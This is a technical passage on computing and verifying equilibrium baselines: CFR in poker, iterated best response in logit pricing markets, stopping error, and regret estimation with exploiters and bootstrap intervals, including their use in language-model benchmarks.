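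Bach or Stravinsky shows the difference. Suppose both players choose Bach in half of the iterations and Stravinsky in the other half, always switching together. Each gets 2.5 on average, while the best fixed choice would have earned 1.5, so neither has any regret. But each player's average strategy is a coin toss. As shown earlier, two players who toss coins independently have a joint payoff of only 2.5 and a regret of 0.25 each. More iterations with the same pattern wouldn't reduce that regret. (A later section considers using the joint record itself as a substitute baseline.)

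The starting point can matter as much as the method. If both players start with a coin toss and the solver calculates expected payoffs exactly, regret matching settles on the mixed equilibrium, with a joint payoff of 2.4. If both start by choosing Bach with probability 0.7, they choose Bach in every later iteration and get a joint payoff of 5. A solver that estimates payoffs from random samples is unlikely to stay at the mixed equilibrium even if both players start with a coin toss, because small errors push play towards one of the pure equilibria, and the random seed determines which one.

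In some general-sum games, low average regret does ensure that the average strategies are close to an equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma, every iteration in which a player cooperates adds to that player's regret. With the temptation of 0.05 used earlier, an average regret of 0.001 means that each player cooperates at most 2 per cent of the time, so the average strategies are close to mutual defection.

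An evaluator can still try CFR on an auction or a bargaining game with hidden information and measure the regret of the average strategies. If the regret is small, the strategies form an ε-equilibrium, whatever method produced them. As the earlier section on ε explains, this doesn't limit the error in the joint payoff.

### Choices that change the baseline

A full pass through a large game tree takes too long to repeat many times. As *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* explains, Monte Carlo versions of CFR instead estimate the updates from part of the tree. Zinkevich and colleagues sampled the cards in each iteration, so each iteration visited 18,496 states instead of about 1.6 trillion. Sampling adds noise, so runs with different seeds stop at different strategies. In Kuhn poker, they may also approach different values of α, although all of these values give the same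 equilibrium payoff.

**Discounting.** Early iterations reflect poor play, so several variants reduce their influence. CFR+ resets negative regret totals to zero and gives later iterations more weight in the average. In the jack example, the reset would remove the regret of −0.125 for checking after the first iteration, and the probability of betting in the third would be 0.27 instead of 0.375. In two-player zero-sum games, such changes affect how fast the algorithm converges but not the equilibrium payoff. In other games, they can lead to a different outcome.

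**Stopping time.** The exploitability of Zinkevich and colleagues' main strategy fell from just under 13 millibets per hand after 200 million iterations to 2.2 after 2 billion (a millibet is a thousandth of the small bet). The right stopping point depends on the effect under study. *StratFormer* (2026), which tests whether an agent can exploit flawed opponents in Leduc poker, ran CFR for a million iterations, until exploitability fell below 0.000001. Even the opponent closest to equilibrium deviated by 0.15, so the solver's remaining error couldn't have affected the results noticeably.

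**Abstraction.** Those 2.2 millibets refer to a simplified game. Two-player limit Texas Hold'em has about 9.2 × 10¹⁷ states, too many for the solver, so Zinkevich and colleagues sorted similar hands into ten groups per betting round and made the player treat all hands in a group alike. This left 1.6 × 10¹² states. They also solved coarser versions and played the resulting strategies against each other in the full game:

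| Groups per round | Exploitability in its own simplified game | Loss to the ten-group strategy in the full game |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.1 | 14 |
| 8 | 2.7 | 6 |
| 10 | 2.2 | – |

The five-group strategy looked almost as good as the ten-group one when each was measured in its own game. But it lost 20 millibets per hand in real poker, so its true exploitability is at least about six times the reported 3.4. Most of that exploitability comes from abstraction error, since the solver residual was small.

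Even a loss to a strong opponent can greatly understate exploitability. An older program, PsOpti4, lost 55 millibets per hand to the ten-group strategy, while a strategy designed to exploit it won 175. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, therefore developed a faster way to calculate best responses in very large games. In 2015, University of Alberta researchers presented Cepheus, a program whose strategy for the full limit game loses at most 0.000986 big blinds per hand to a perfect opponent. (The big blind is a compulsory bet that serves as poker's unit of account.)

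A learned model of the game can introduce a similar error. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025) solves simplified parts of a game with CFR+ and then measures exploitability in the original game. It attributes most of the remaining exploitability to the learned model's wrong rewards, which more solver iterations would not fix.

### Solvers as the reference in tests of language models

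Poker tests of language models use solvers either as opponents or as answer keys. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, and Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, have models play against a solver. Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*, and Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *PokerBench*, compare models' decisions with a solver's. They support the accuracy of their references in different ways:

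| Evaluation | Reference | Score | Evidence of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provost and colleagues | GTO Wizard AI, two-player no-limit hold'em | Winnings | "Close to zero exploitability"; a win over the 2018 champion program |
| Dai and colleagues | CFR+ for Leduc poker, a neural version of CFR for limit hold'em | Winnings | CFR+'s proof of convergence |
| Wang and colleagues | A commercial solver, no-limit hold'em | Distance from the solver's probabilities | Distance from equilibrium below 0.3 per cent of the pot |
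| Zhuang and colleagues | Two solvers, six-player no-limit hold'em | Agreement with the solver's main action | Solvers trained to be unexploitable |

When the solver is the opponent, the zero point needs no computation, because two players who use the same strategy and regularly swap seats each win nothing on average. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), for example, plots its agents' winnings against a computed equilibrium with this zero line. The solver's strategy is only approximate, however, so a true equilibrium player would win between zero and the solver's exploitability on average.

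A clear loss is informative even if the solver is inaccurate. Provost and colleagues had each model play 5,000 hands against the solver and used a statistical correction for luck. The best model in March 2026, GPT-5.3, lost 16 big blinds per hundred hands, with a standard deviation of 3. Apart from sampling error, a strategy that loses that much to any opponent is exploitable by at least that much. The solver's exploitability matters more when scores are near zero. *PokerSkill* (2026) reports that a language model restricted to reasonable actions by expert-written rules can compete with solver-based systems. Judging such an agent requires a more precise figure for the solver's exploitability than "close to zero".

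A score of zero doesn't prove that a player is following the equilibrium either. Provost and colleagues give the example of a rock-paper-scissors player who always chooses rock, which breaks even against an equilibrium opponent but loses every time to an opponent who notices. Their benchmark detects actions that lose money against the solver, but not acceptable actions played with the wrong frequency.

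The choice among exact equilibria can also change the score. Suppose the second player in Kuhn poker wrongly calls bets when holding the jack. The mistake loses one extra chip whenever the first player bets the king, or α/2 chips per hand on average. That average loss is zero against an equilibrium opponent with α = 0 and 0.167 chips per hand against one with α = 1/3.

Dai and colleagues' results show that sampling noise and solver error can each be as large as the effect being measured. GPT-4o and o4-mini each lost 8 chips to CFR+ over 100 games of Leduc poker, or 0.08 per game. If the result of a single game has a standard deviation of 3 chips, the total over 100 independent games has a standard deviation of 30 chips. A proof that a solver converges doesn't establish how accurate it was when it stopped. Li, Schultz and colleagues measured a mean regret of 0.0957 for plain CFR after 100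 iterations on Leduc poker, slightly more than the models' loss per game.

Answer keys raise a different problem, because a limit on a strategy's regret doesn't limit the error in its probabilities. Wang and colleagues asked models for the probability of each action and measured how far these were from the solver's probabilities. Giving the models rules derived from the solver reduced the average distance from 0.211 to 0.100. The solver's residual is at most 0.3 per cent of the pot, or 0.06 big blinds in a pot of 20, but two strategies with the same regret can differ completely in their probabilities. In Kuhn poker, one exact equilibrium never opens with a bet when holding the king (α = 0), while another always does (α = 1/3). At that decision, a model that played one would be as far as possible from an answer key based on the other.

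Zhuang and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping only situations in which the solver chooses one action more than half the time. GPT-4 agreed with the solver in 53.55 per cent of them. But if the equilibrium strategy chooses the main action 60 per cent of the time, a player following it would score only 60 per cent, while a player who always chose that action would score 100 per cent and be easier to exploit. The benchmark also uses six-player poker, where CFR's convergence proof doesn't apply, so even a solver with zero average regret might not produce equilibrium strategies.

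## Iterated best response: procedure and stopping error

When sellers choose prices from a continuous range, there is no finite payoff table or game tree to solve. The usual alternative is to let simulated sellers respond to one another until their prices stop changing. The empirical game for the linear pricing market already worked this way, with each round adding the best response to the previous price. When the demand formula is known, the rounds take almost no computing time, and the main risk is stopping too early.

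### The procedure

1. Choose a starting price for each seller.
2. For each seller, find the price that maximizes its profit while the other prices stay fixed.
3. Replace the old prices with these best responses.
4. Stop if no price has changed by more than a set tolerance, or if the number of rounds has reached a cap. Otherwise return to step 2.

If the prices stop changing altogether, every seller is already playing a best response, so the prices are a Nash equilibrium.

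In simultaneous updating, all sellers respond to the previous round's prices. In sequential, or Gauss–Seidel, updating, each seller responds to the latest prices, including those that other sellers have already changed in the current round. With two sellers, one sequential round makes as much progress as two simultaneous rounds.

### A logit duopoly, round by round

In the standard logit market for language-model sellers, product quality is 2, unit cost is 1 and the differentiation parameter μ is 0.25. The appendix to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* derives the best response for two sellers. At the most profitable price, the slope of the profit curve is zero (the first-order condition), which gives

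p = 1 + 0.25 / (1 − s)

where s is the seller's own market share. The share depends on p, so the solver has to search for the price that satisfies the equation. There is only one, because the left side rises with p and the right side falls.

Suppose both sellers start at cost, 1.00. The best response to a rival's price of 1.00 is 1.3186, because a seller charging that price gets a market share of 0.2154, and 1 + 0.25 / (1 − 0.2154) = 1.3186. Both sellers move to 1.3186, and the next round starts there. The table shows simultaneous updating from cost and from the monopoly price.

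| Round | Price, starting at cost | Last change | Remaining error | Price, starting at monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0000 | – | 0.4729 | 1.9250 |
| 1 | 1.3186 | 0.3186 | 0.1543 | 1.6617 |
| 2 | 1.4117 | 0.0931 | 0.0612 | 1.5547 |
| 3 | 1.4477 | 0.0360 | 0.0252 | 1.5080 |
| 4 | 1.4624 | 0.0147 | 0.0105 | 1.4878 |
| 5 | 1.4685 | 0.0061 | 0.0044 | 1.4792 |
| 6 | 1.4711 | 0.0026 | 0.0019 | 1.4756 |
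| 7 | 1.4721 | 0.0011 | 0.0008 | 1.4740 |

Both runs approach 1.4729, and after about 21 rounds the prices change by less than 10⁻⁸ per round. This price satisfies the first-order condition, because when both sellers charge 1.4729, each has a share of 0.4714, and 1 + 0.25 / 0.5286 is again 1.4729. At the monopoly price of 1.925, the right side of the condition is only 1.394, so the condition does not hold.

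The same test can estimate the error in an unfinished run. At the round-7 price of 1.4721, the right side is 1.4730. The gap of 0.0009 is close to the true error of 0.0008.

### When it converges

The rounds are certain to converge if the best responses form a contraction, meaning that for some number κ below 1, whenever two sets of prices differ by at most D, the best responses to them differ by at most κD. Each round then multiplies the distance to equilibrium by κ or less. A contraction also rules out a second equilibrium, because best responses leave equilibrium prices unchanged, so two equilibria would stay the same distance apart instead of moving closer.

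The value of κ depends on how strongly rivals shift a player's marginal payoff and how sharply the player's payoff curves around its peak. *Equilibrium and Pricing in Consumer Networks with Nonlinear Utilities* (2026) proves that if the curvature is at least m, a shift of z in the marginal payoff moves the best response by at most z/m. A player with a sharply peaked payoff therefore reacts little to rivals.

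With linear demand, κ is easy to calculate. Each seller's ratio is the sum of the absolute effects of rival prices on its demand, divided by the absolute effect of its own price, and κ is half the largest ratio. In the market with demand 2.5 − p + 0.4r, the ratio is 0.4 and κ is 0.2, so each round removes at least four fifths of the error. A linear market is also a good test of a new solver because Wu and Zeevi's linear equations give the exact equilibrium prices directly. In this example, the solver should return 1.5625.

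Chen, Jiang and Jasin (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-product Pricing*, extend the result to some nonlinear demand functions. They assume that, at every allowed set of prices, the combined effect of rival prices on a seller's marginal revenue (the extra revenue from a slightly higher price) is at most κ times the effect of the seller's own price, with κ below 1. Under this condition there is only one equilibrium, and simultaneous best responses converge to it from any allowed starting prices.

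That theorem doesn't cover logit markets, because it assumes that demand is concave in prices, whereas logit demand flattens out as prices rise. For logit demand, though, the first-order condition leads to a similar result. If one rival raises its price slightly, a seller's best response rises by the following fraction of the increase:

own share × rival's share / (1 − own share)

Because some customers buy nothing, the rivals' combined share is less than 1 minus the seller's own share. The fractions for all rivals therefore add up to less than the seller's own share. With the standard parameters, that share is at most 0.69 at any best response, so the rounds converge from any starting point. In the duopoly, κ is about 0.42 near equilibrium and never exceeds 0.44. In Lee's four-seller market, it is about 0.24 near equilibrium.

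Under a contraction, the order in which players update doesn't change the equilibrium they reach. *Convergence of Pacing Dynamics in Second-Price Auction Markets* (2026) studies auctions where each bidder scales its bids to stay within a budget. If a dominance condition on spending holds, best responses converge to a single equilibrium even when bidders update at different times. The condition always holds in first-price auctions.

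Fast convergence tends to come with little headroom. Chen and colleagues assume that other prices affect a product's demand by at most a fraction d of its own-price effect, and that its price affects demand for other products by at most the same fraction. With linear demand, equilibrium revenue is then at least 4(1 − d) / (2 − d)² of the joint maximum. For d = 0.5, κ is at most 0.25 and the headroom is at most 11 per cent of the joint maximum. The solver needs few rounds in such a market, but its result must be especially accurate for scoring.

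### Why the stopping tolerance is not the error

A tolerance of 0.001 means that the last round changed no price by more than 0.001. Later rounds could still have added many more small changes in the same direction. If the last change was d and the best responses contract by a factor κ:

1. The next change would be at most κd, the one after that κ²d, and so on.
2. The distance to the equilibrium is at most the sum of all these changes.
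3. That sum is κd + κ²d + κ³d + … = κd / (1 − κ).

The last column of the table below shows the tolerance that keeps the price error under 0.0027. In the logit duopoly, a price error of that size changes a profit score near zero by 0.01.

| κ | Largest error, as a multiple of the last change | Largest error after a change of 0.001 | Tolerance for a price error of 0.0027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.0003 | 0.011 |
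| 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.0007 | 0.0037 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.009 | 0.0003 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.099 | 0.000027 |

With κ = 0.99, a solver that stops after a change of 0.001 can still be 0.099 from the equilibrium. In the duopoly, that error is 22 per cent of the distance between the Nash and monopoly prices.

Full best responses in the duopoly converge much faster than that, but a damped solver can be this slow. Analysts use damping to suppress cycles. It moves each price only a fraction λ of the way to its best response, so the contraction factor becomes 1 − λ(1 − κ). With λ = 0.0172, the duopoly's factor rises from 0.42 to 0.99. A run that starts at the monopoly price and stops once the change is below 0.001 then ends at about 1.57 instead of the Nash price of 1.473. With 1.57 as the baseline, sellers who charge exactly the Nash price would score about −0.28 on a price index.

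The solution is to measure the gap between the current prices and the full best responses, whatever step the solver takes. The price error is at most that gap divided by 1 − κ, where κ is the undamped factor. In the damped run, the gap is still almost 0.06 at the end, so the solver hasn't finished.

If κ is unknown, it can be estimated by the ratio of the last two changes. In the run from cost, this ratio is 0.0011 / 0.0026, or about 0.42. The formula then gives a remaining error of 0.0008, and adding this to 1.4721 gives the correct price of 1.4729. Ratios from early rounds can be misleading. The second change in that run is only 0.29 times the first, which would suggest faster convergence than occurs in later rounds.

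Two runs, one starting below the equilibrium and one above, can also bracket it without any estimate of κ. In this market, a seller's best response rises with its rival's price, so each run stays on the side of the equilibrium where it started. After seven rounds, the two runs in the duopoly table place the Nash price between 1.4721 and 1.4740. This method doesn't work if a player's best response falls when a rival's choice rises, as in many models where firms choose quantities, because successive rounds then overshoot in alternate directions.

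Errors in the best responses add to the stopping error. If each best response is off by up to η, the final prices can be off by η / (1 − κ), even if the rounds continue forever. One common cause is an optimizer that stops when profit no longer improves noticeably. Profit is nearly flat around its peak, so in the duopoly a price error of 10⁻⁴ lowers a seller's profit by only about 10⁻⁸. A tolerance of 10⁻⁸ on profit therefore allows an error of 10⁻⁴ in each best response, and nearly twice that in the final prices. Restricting prices to a grid has a similar effect and can also create several equilibria.

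### How studies of language-model sellers compute the baseline

Two identical sellers charge the same price in a symmetric equilibrium, so that price can be found from one equation, the first-order condition with both prices equal. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* uses this shortcut for its two-seller market, where the solution is 1.4729. The shortcut requires no rounds of best responses, and readers can check the answer with a calculator. It can't rule out an equilibrium in which the sellers charge different prices, but the contraction argument does.

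Lee computes the Nash price by iterated best response and the monopoly price by maximizing the sellers' joint profit. The experiment script stores both prices with each run, so anyone who later finds an error in the baseline can rescore the data. Lee doesn't report a tolerance or a starting price, but the reported market shares are enough to check the Nash price. A Nash share of 0.246 implies a price of 1 + 0.25 / 0.754 = 1.332, against the listed 1.331, and rounding in the share could explain the difference. With κ at about 0.24, even a loose tolerance of 0.01 would leave an error of about 0.003.

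*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) includes a test of how far two language-model sellers collude in a logit duopoly. The paper states that best-response dynamics converge to the Nash equilibrium. The market-share argument above supports this for any logit duopoly in which some customers can choose to buy nothing.

Tian gives the most detailed stopping rule. Its solver for the nested logit markets updates both prices simultaneously, starting from random prices between the lowest marginal cost and the highest monopoly price. It searches for each seller's best response between that seller's own cost and the highest monopoly price. It stops when the prices change by less than 10⁻⁸ or after 1,000 rounds.

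A run that meets this tolerance is almost certainly accurate enough. Suppose the starting price is about 1 away from the equilibrium and the error shrinks by a constant factor each round. The changes between rounds can fall below 10⁻⁸ within 1,000 rounds only if that factor is below about 0.986, and the remaining error is then less than one millionth.

A run that reaches the cap has no such guarantee. If each round multiplied the error by 0.998, 13.5 per cent of the initial error would remain after 1,000 rounds, and a run that cycles could stop anywhere in its cycle. In describing the solver, Tian doesn't state whether any run reached the cap, or which price would have been the baseline if one had. An evaluator can avoid this doubt by recording the number of rounds and the last change for every baseline, and by treating a capped run as failed until a separate check confirms the price.

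The price sensitivities in Tian's markets also drift from period to period. The solver still needs to find the equilibrium only once, because demand and profit in the model depend only on each price divided by its sensitivity parameter. It can solve for these rescaled prices and then multiply them by the current parameters in each period. A tolerance on rescaled prices also has the same meaning in every market, whereas a tolerance of 0.001 on unscaled prices is much stricter for a price of 15 than for a price of 1.5.

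### Markets with limited stock

Friedrich and colleagues had no formula for the two benchmark prices because their sellers can run out of stock, so they computed each benchmark separately. They found the monopoly price by having a single optimizer choose all the prices to maximize total profit, subject to each seller's stock limit. They found the Nash price by applying sequential best responses to the one-move version of the 20-period selling season, solving one seller's problem at a time against the other's latest prices until the prices converged. They don't give a numerical tolerance for this step.

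Each best response is hard to compute because the model rounds sales down to whole units, so profit jumps as the price changes and can have many local peaks. The researchers used Bonmin, an optimizer that can handle large problems of this kind but may settle on a local peak, and started it from several points to reduce that risk.

A proof and a comparison with theory support the result, but neither measures the solver's numerical error. The proof shows that an exact solution of the one-move game is also a Nash equilibrium of the real game, in which sellers see each other's prices and remaining stock every period. A seller gains nothing from a price plan that would sell out early, because it could raise its price at the moment of selling out and earn at least as much. The computed prices also change with the stock limit as theory predicts, and they match the unlimited-stock prices when stock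 is plentiful.

At the published Nash price of 1.693, the demand formula gives sales of 436 units per seller per period, but the paper reports 440, which is also the stock limit. If one seller charges 1.693, the other can cut its price to 1.689, sell all 440 units and earn about 0.3 per cent more. Both sellers would sell exactly 440 units at a price of 1.675. A misprint, a local peak or an early stop could each explain the difference.

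The effect on the score is much larger than 0.3 per cent because the stock limit leaves little headroom. If the index used the profit at 1.693, its zero point was too high by about 13 per cent of the headroom. Friedrich and colleagues report average scores of 0.43 and 0.23 for their two types of learning algorithm. With a Nash price of 1.675, those scores would be about 0.50 and 0.33, assuming both sellers earned the same.

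The published price for unlimited stock, 1.471, is also slightly below the 1.4729 that the first-order condition gives. Selling only whole units accounts for part of this gap. The gap matters less here because it would change a profit score near zero by only about 0.007.

Limited stock also slows convergence. When the limit binds, a seller charges the highest price at which it still sells everything. If the rival raises its price by 0.010, the seller can raise its own by about 0.008, so κ is 0.79 instead of 0.42. The error can then be 3.7 times the last change with simultaneous updating and 1.6 times with sequential updating.

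In a single period, a seller with 440 units can avoid local peaks by having a computer try just 440 prices: the highest price that sells one unit, the highest that sells two, and so on. Because the 20-period equilibrium repeats the single-period prices, the same search can check the baseline for the whole season.

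## Checking a computed equilibrium: how regret is measured and mismeasured

The flaw in the published Nash price of 1.693 came to light through a check that works for any baseline, whatever solver produced it:

1. Fix the strategies of all players but one.
2. Search for the strategy that pays the remaining player most.
3. Subtract what that player gets from its computed strategy. The difference is its regret.
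4. Repeat for every player.

A large regret rules out a baseline, but a small one doesn't guarantee the right payoff (see the section on ε). A weak search for deviations underestimates regret, while noisy payoffs can lead to overestimates. Studies also differ in how they combine the players' regrets.

### Largest, mean or sum

Suppose three players can each contribute to a shared project. Each contribution is worth 1 to every player, including the contributor, and a solver returns the profile in which all three contribute.

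| Player | Cost of contributing | Payoff if all contribute | Payoff after withdrawing | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.06 | 1.94 | 2.00 | 0.06 |
| B | 1.03 | 1.97 | 2.00 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.90 | 2.10 | 2.00 | 0 |

Player C's regret is 0 rather than −0.10, because keeping the current strategy is always an option. The largest regret is 0.06, the mean is 0.03 and the sum is 0.09. With a tolerance of 0.05, the profile passes on the mean and fails on the other two measures. An evaluator who relied on the mean would set the baseline at 6.01, whereas the joint payoff is 2.1 at the only equilibrium, where only C contributes.

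*Scaling Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Cassell, 2014) uses the largest regret among the players, as does *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026), under the name "Nash gap". Yu and colleagues use the mean, as do Li, Schultz and colleagues, and the economics survey that ran CFR on Kuhn poker used the sum. With n players, the largest regret lies between the mean and n times the mean, so if the published mean for three players is 0.03, one player's regret could be as high as 0.09. Only the largest regret matches the definition of an ε-equilibrium, and listing each player's regret next to it lets readers convert to the other measures.

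### Exact best responses

Against fixed opponents, a mixed strategy earns a weighted average of what its pure strategies earn, so it can't beat the best of them. In a payoff table, finding a player's best response therefore only requires comparing that player's pure strategies.

As the section on empirical games showed, checking one profile needs only part of the payoff table, and with many players that part can be tiny. Cassell's example is a game with 100 players and three strategies each, which has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ pure profiles. Checking a pure profile in this game requires only the payoffs for that profile and the 200 others that a single player can reach by switching.

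In a game tree, fixing the opponent's strategy turns the game into a decision problem for one player. A program can solve it backwards from the final moves, choosing the best action at each information set. Yu and colleagues computed exact regrets this way for games with up to 27 million information sets. Their three largest games have at least 10²⁰, too many for an exact search.

A policy that closely imitates a known equilibrium can still have high regret, so it is still necessary to search for profitable deviations. Analysts sometimes train one network to copy a mixture of many policies, as Yu and colleagues did for one of their comparison methods. But a deviating player can steer the game into situations that never arise in equilibrium play, where the network had no examples to copy. Bergerault and colleagues adapt an earlier example in which a policy reproduces all observed equilibrium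 behaviour perfectly, yet its regret grows in proportion to the effective length of the game.

### Trained exploiters give a lower bound

When an exact search is impossible, researchers train an exploiter, an agent that learns to earn as much as it can against the fixed strategies. The true best response earns at least as much as any exploiter, so the exploiter's gain is a lower bound on regret, apart from sampling error. If the exploiter is weak, researchers can greatly underestimate the regret of a bad baseline.

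In the linear pricing market, for example, a seller can gain 0.171 by undercutting the collusive price of 2.08. An exploiter that gets stuck at 2.03 finds a gain of only 0.039, and one that tries only higher prices finds none.

Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained an agent called Solly to play a reduced form of Liar's Poker, where players bid on how often a digit occurs across all hands. They saved copies of Solly at several stages of training and trained exploiters against each one, using deep Q-networks, which learn to predict the payoff of each action. In the three-player game, each exploiter trained for a million steps, taking one seat while Solly took the other two. The exploiters won about 1.0 unit per round against a Solly with 10,000 training steps and about 0.25 against much later versions. A player who won every round with a successful bid would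 average 2 units.

These figures are the exploiters' winnings, not their gains over what Solly would earn in the same seat. But the game is zero-sum, so three copies of Solly win nothing on average across the seats. The exploiters' winnings averaged over the seats therefore equal their mean gain, though the largest gain in any one seat may be higher.

Solly may have become harder to exploit, or the exploiters may have become worse at finding its remaining weaknesses. Dewey and colleagues also tried an exploiter with hidden layers four times as large, which did no better, so network size was probably not the limit. But a larger network trained in the same way can miss the same weaknesses. Even the lower figure shows that Solly's strategy is not an exact equilibrium.

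Matches against strong players are a much weaker test. In the two-player game, expert humans won 4 units per 100 hands from Solly, with a standard error of 10, which is compatible with Solly having no weakness. A trained exploiter won 12 units per 100 hands, with a standard error of 3.

Using several kinds of exploiter makes it less likely that all of them miss the same deviation. In *Mean-Field Diffuser*, Li, Wang and Jin (2026) study populations of up to 10,000 agents. They replace one agent with an exploiter, repeat this with three independently trained exploiters, and report the highest gain. Two exploiters use the reinforcement-learning methods REINFORCE and PPO, and the third is greedy, always picking the action with the highest estimated value. The PPO and greedy exploiters each reached at least 97 per cent of the REINFORCE exploiter's result in two environments and at least 94 per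 cent in the third. Such agreement between different methods is better evidence than a larger network of the same kind would give, but all three could still miss the same deviation.

Li, Wang and Jin rescale regret in a way that makes some of their results hard to interpret. They multiply the maximum reward per step by the number of steps, divide by one minus the discount factor, and then divide regret by the result. Even without the number of steps, that divisor would be at least as large as any possible discounted return, so in their 50-step environment a gain equal to the largest possible return would appear as 0.02 or less. The published value for their own method is below 0.02, so if they applied the formula as printed, readers can learn almost nothing from it. Dividing regret by the headroom avoids this problem.

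In their three largest games, Yu and colleagues trained a PPO exploiter from scratch against each saved policy, using 10,000 updates each time. The equal budget makes comparisons between solvers fairer, but each figure is still a lower bound. They also had NashPG play 1,024 games against each rival solver's policy, and the rankings from the two tests broadly agreed.

As in the poker benchmarks, a loss in such a match sets a lower bound on the loser's regret. In Battleship, NashPG won an average of 0.174 per game against a solver called neural fictitious self-play. Because the game is zero-sum and the players took random seats, that solver's mean regret is at least 0.174, apart from sampling error. The result does not limit how large NashPG's regret could be.

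An evaluator can test an exploiter on a profile whose regret is known, such as a deliberately flawed strategy in a smaller game. In the pricing market, the exploiter that stopped at 2.03 would have found only 23 per cent of the known gain. If an exploiter fails such a test, its failure to exploit the real baseline is only weak evidence that the baseline has low regret.

### Noise can make regret look too high

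Suppose a baseline is an exact equilibrium in which a player is indifferent between 20 strategies, so every true gain is zero. An evaluator simulates each strategy 100 times against the other players' equilibrium strategies. If the payoff of a single run has a standard deviation of 0.1, each average has a standard error of 0.1 / √100 = 0.01.

Some averages will be too high and others too low, but regret is calculated from the highest one. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of 20 averages is expected to be 1.87 standard errors above the true value. The exact equilibrium therefore appears to have a regret of about 0.019. The table gives the average false regret for other numbers of strategies and runs.

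| Strategies compared | 100 runs each | 400 runs each | 10,000 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.0012 |
| 20 | 0.019 | 0.009 | 0.0019 |
| 100 | 0.025 | 0.013 | 0.0025 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.0032 |

A wider search makes this bias worse, although it reduces the risk of missing a profitable deviation. The two errors may not cancel, because the risk of a missed deviation depends on the quality of the search and the bias depends on the number of runs.

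The remedy is to pick the deviation with the highest average in one set of runs, then simulate it and the equilibrium strategy again to measure its gain. Luck in the first set doesn't carry over to the second, so the average measured gain in the example is zero, as it should be.

The new estimate can be slightly too low when a profitable deviation exists. If one of the 20 strategies truly gains 0.03 and the others gain nothing, the first sample identifies it about 85 per cent of the time, so the gain estimated from the second sample averages about 0.025. The estimate is again a lower bound on average, but more runs in the first sample bring it closer to the true gain.

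The same bias arises when researchers report the best of several exploiters or the best checkpoint from a training run. Li, Wang and Jin averaged 1,000 episodes for each term in the gain and do not report re-evaluating the best exploiter on new episodes. With three exploiters, the bias is small, at most about 0.027 standard deviations of a single episode's payoff. Dewey and colleagues avoided the bias by averaging the last ten evaluations instead of choosing the best one.

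Checking an equilibrium on the data that produced it causes the opposite error. It underestimates regret, because the solver has already minimized regret on that payoff table. The evaluator needs either fresh runs or a method that accounts for the noise in the old ones.

### Bootstrap intervals for regret

Wiedenbeck, Cassell and Wellman (2014), in *Bootstrap Statistics for Empirical Games*, estimate this uncertainty by resampling the recorded runs:

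1. For each profile in the table, draw as many runs as the original sample contains, with replacement, so that some runs appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Average the drawn runs to build a new payoff table.
3. Calculate the regret of the original candidate equilibrium in the new table.
4. Repeat many times. The 95th percentile of the results is an upper limit on regret with roughly 95 per cent confidence.

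If one run gives payoffs for several players, the analyst should draw whole runs to preserve any correlation between those payoffs.

Wiedenbeck and colleagues had no proof that these limits are accurate, so they tested them on games with known payoffs. They generated 1,000 games for each synthetic setting, added noise, computed equilibria from the noisy data, and counted how often the true regret fell below the limit. They also used a credit network simulator, averaging 20 runs for each observation. The table shows results for mixed equilibria, with payoffs on a scale of roughly 0 to 100.

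| Game | Observations per profile | True regret below the limit | Upper limit on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random payoffs, normal noise | 10 | 95.1% | 25.9 |
| Random payoffs, normal noise | 100 | 95.5% | 6.3 |
| Random payoffs, two-peaked noise | 10 | 95.7% | 50.1 |
| Random payoffs, two-peaked noise | 100 | 94.9% | 12.7 |
| Congestion game | 10 | 96.6% | 18.1 |
| Congestion game | 100 | 94.1% | 1.8 |
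| Credit network | 10 | 99.7% | 1.04 |
| Credit network | 100 | 92.7% | 0.23 |

The limits' coverage was close to the nominal 95 per cent in the synthetic games, but less consistent in the credit network and less reliable with very few observations. After ten observations with two-peaked noise, the limits were so high that a player at an equilibrium of the noisy table might still be able to gain half of the payoff range by switching strategy.

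Wiedenbeck and colleagues also used the intervals to decide when to stop simulating. In the noisiest random games, the common rule of stopping once the computed equilibrium no longer changes took 79 observations per profile and left an average regret of 2.64. Stopping once the bootstrap limit fell to 0.5 took 94 observations and left an average regret of 0.93. The median was almost zero, but a few profiles with high regret raised the average above the 0.5 target, and the limit held in only 90 per cent of cases. They recommend collecting extra observations when payoffs are this noisy.

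Another of their rules tests a single candidate and continues until the whole interval lies on one side of the tolerance. Over 1,000 trials in each setting, it classified between 92 and 99.5 per cent of candidates correctly. But in the credit network without pre-averaged observations, with a tolerance of 0.05, it confirmed none of the 96 candidates that truly met the tolerance. It wrongly rejected 12 and was still undecided about the other 84 after using all 2,644 observations.

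### Choosing which strategies to simulate

The bootstrap works with whatever runs the analyst has. Jecmen, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *Bounding Regret in Empirical Games*, instead choose each run to narrow the interval for regret as quickly as possible. They treat this as a bandit problem, in which a decision-maker repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs. Each run records the payoff of one strategy while the other players follow the candidate equilibrium. Their method works as follows:

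1. Run every strategy once.
2. For each possible deviation, calculate its estimated gain and a margin of error.
3. Find the deviation with the highest gain plus margin.
4. Run the strategy that would narrow that margin most. It may be the deviation itself or a strategy in the equilibrium mix, because the gain depends on both.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the interval for the leading deviation is as narrow as required.

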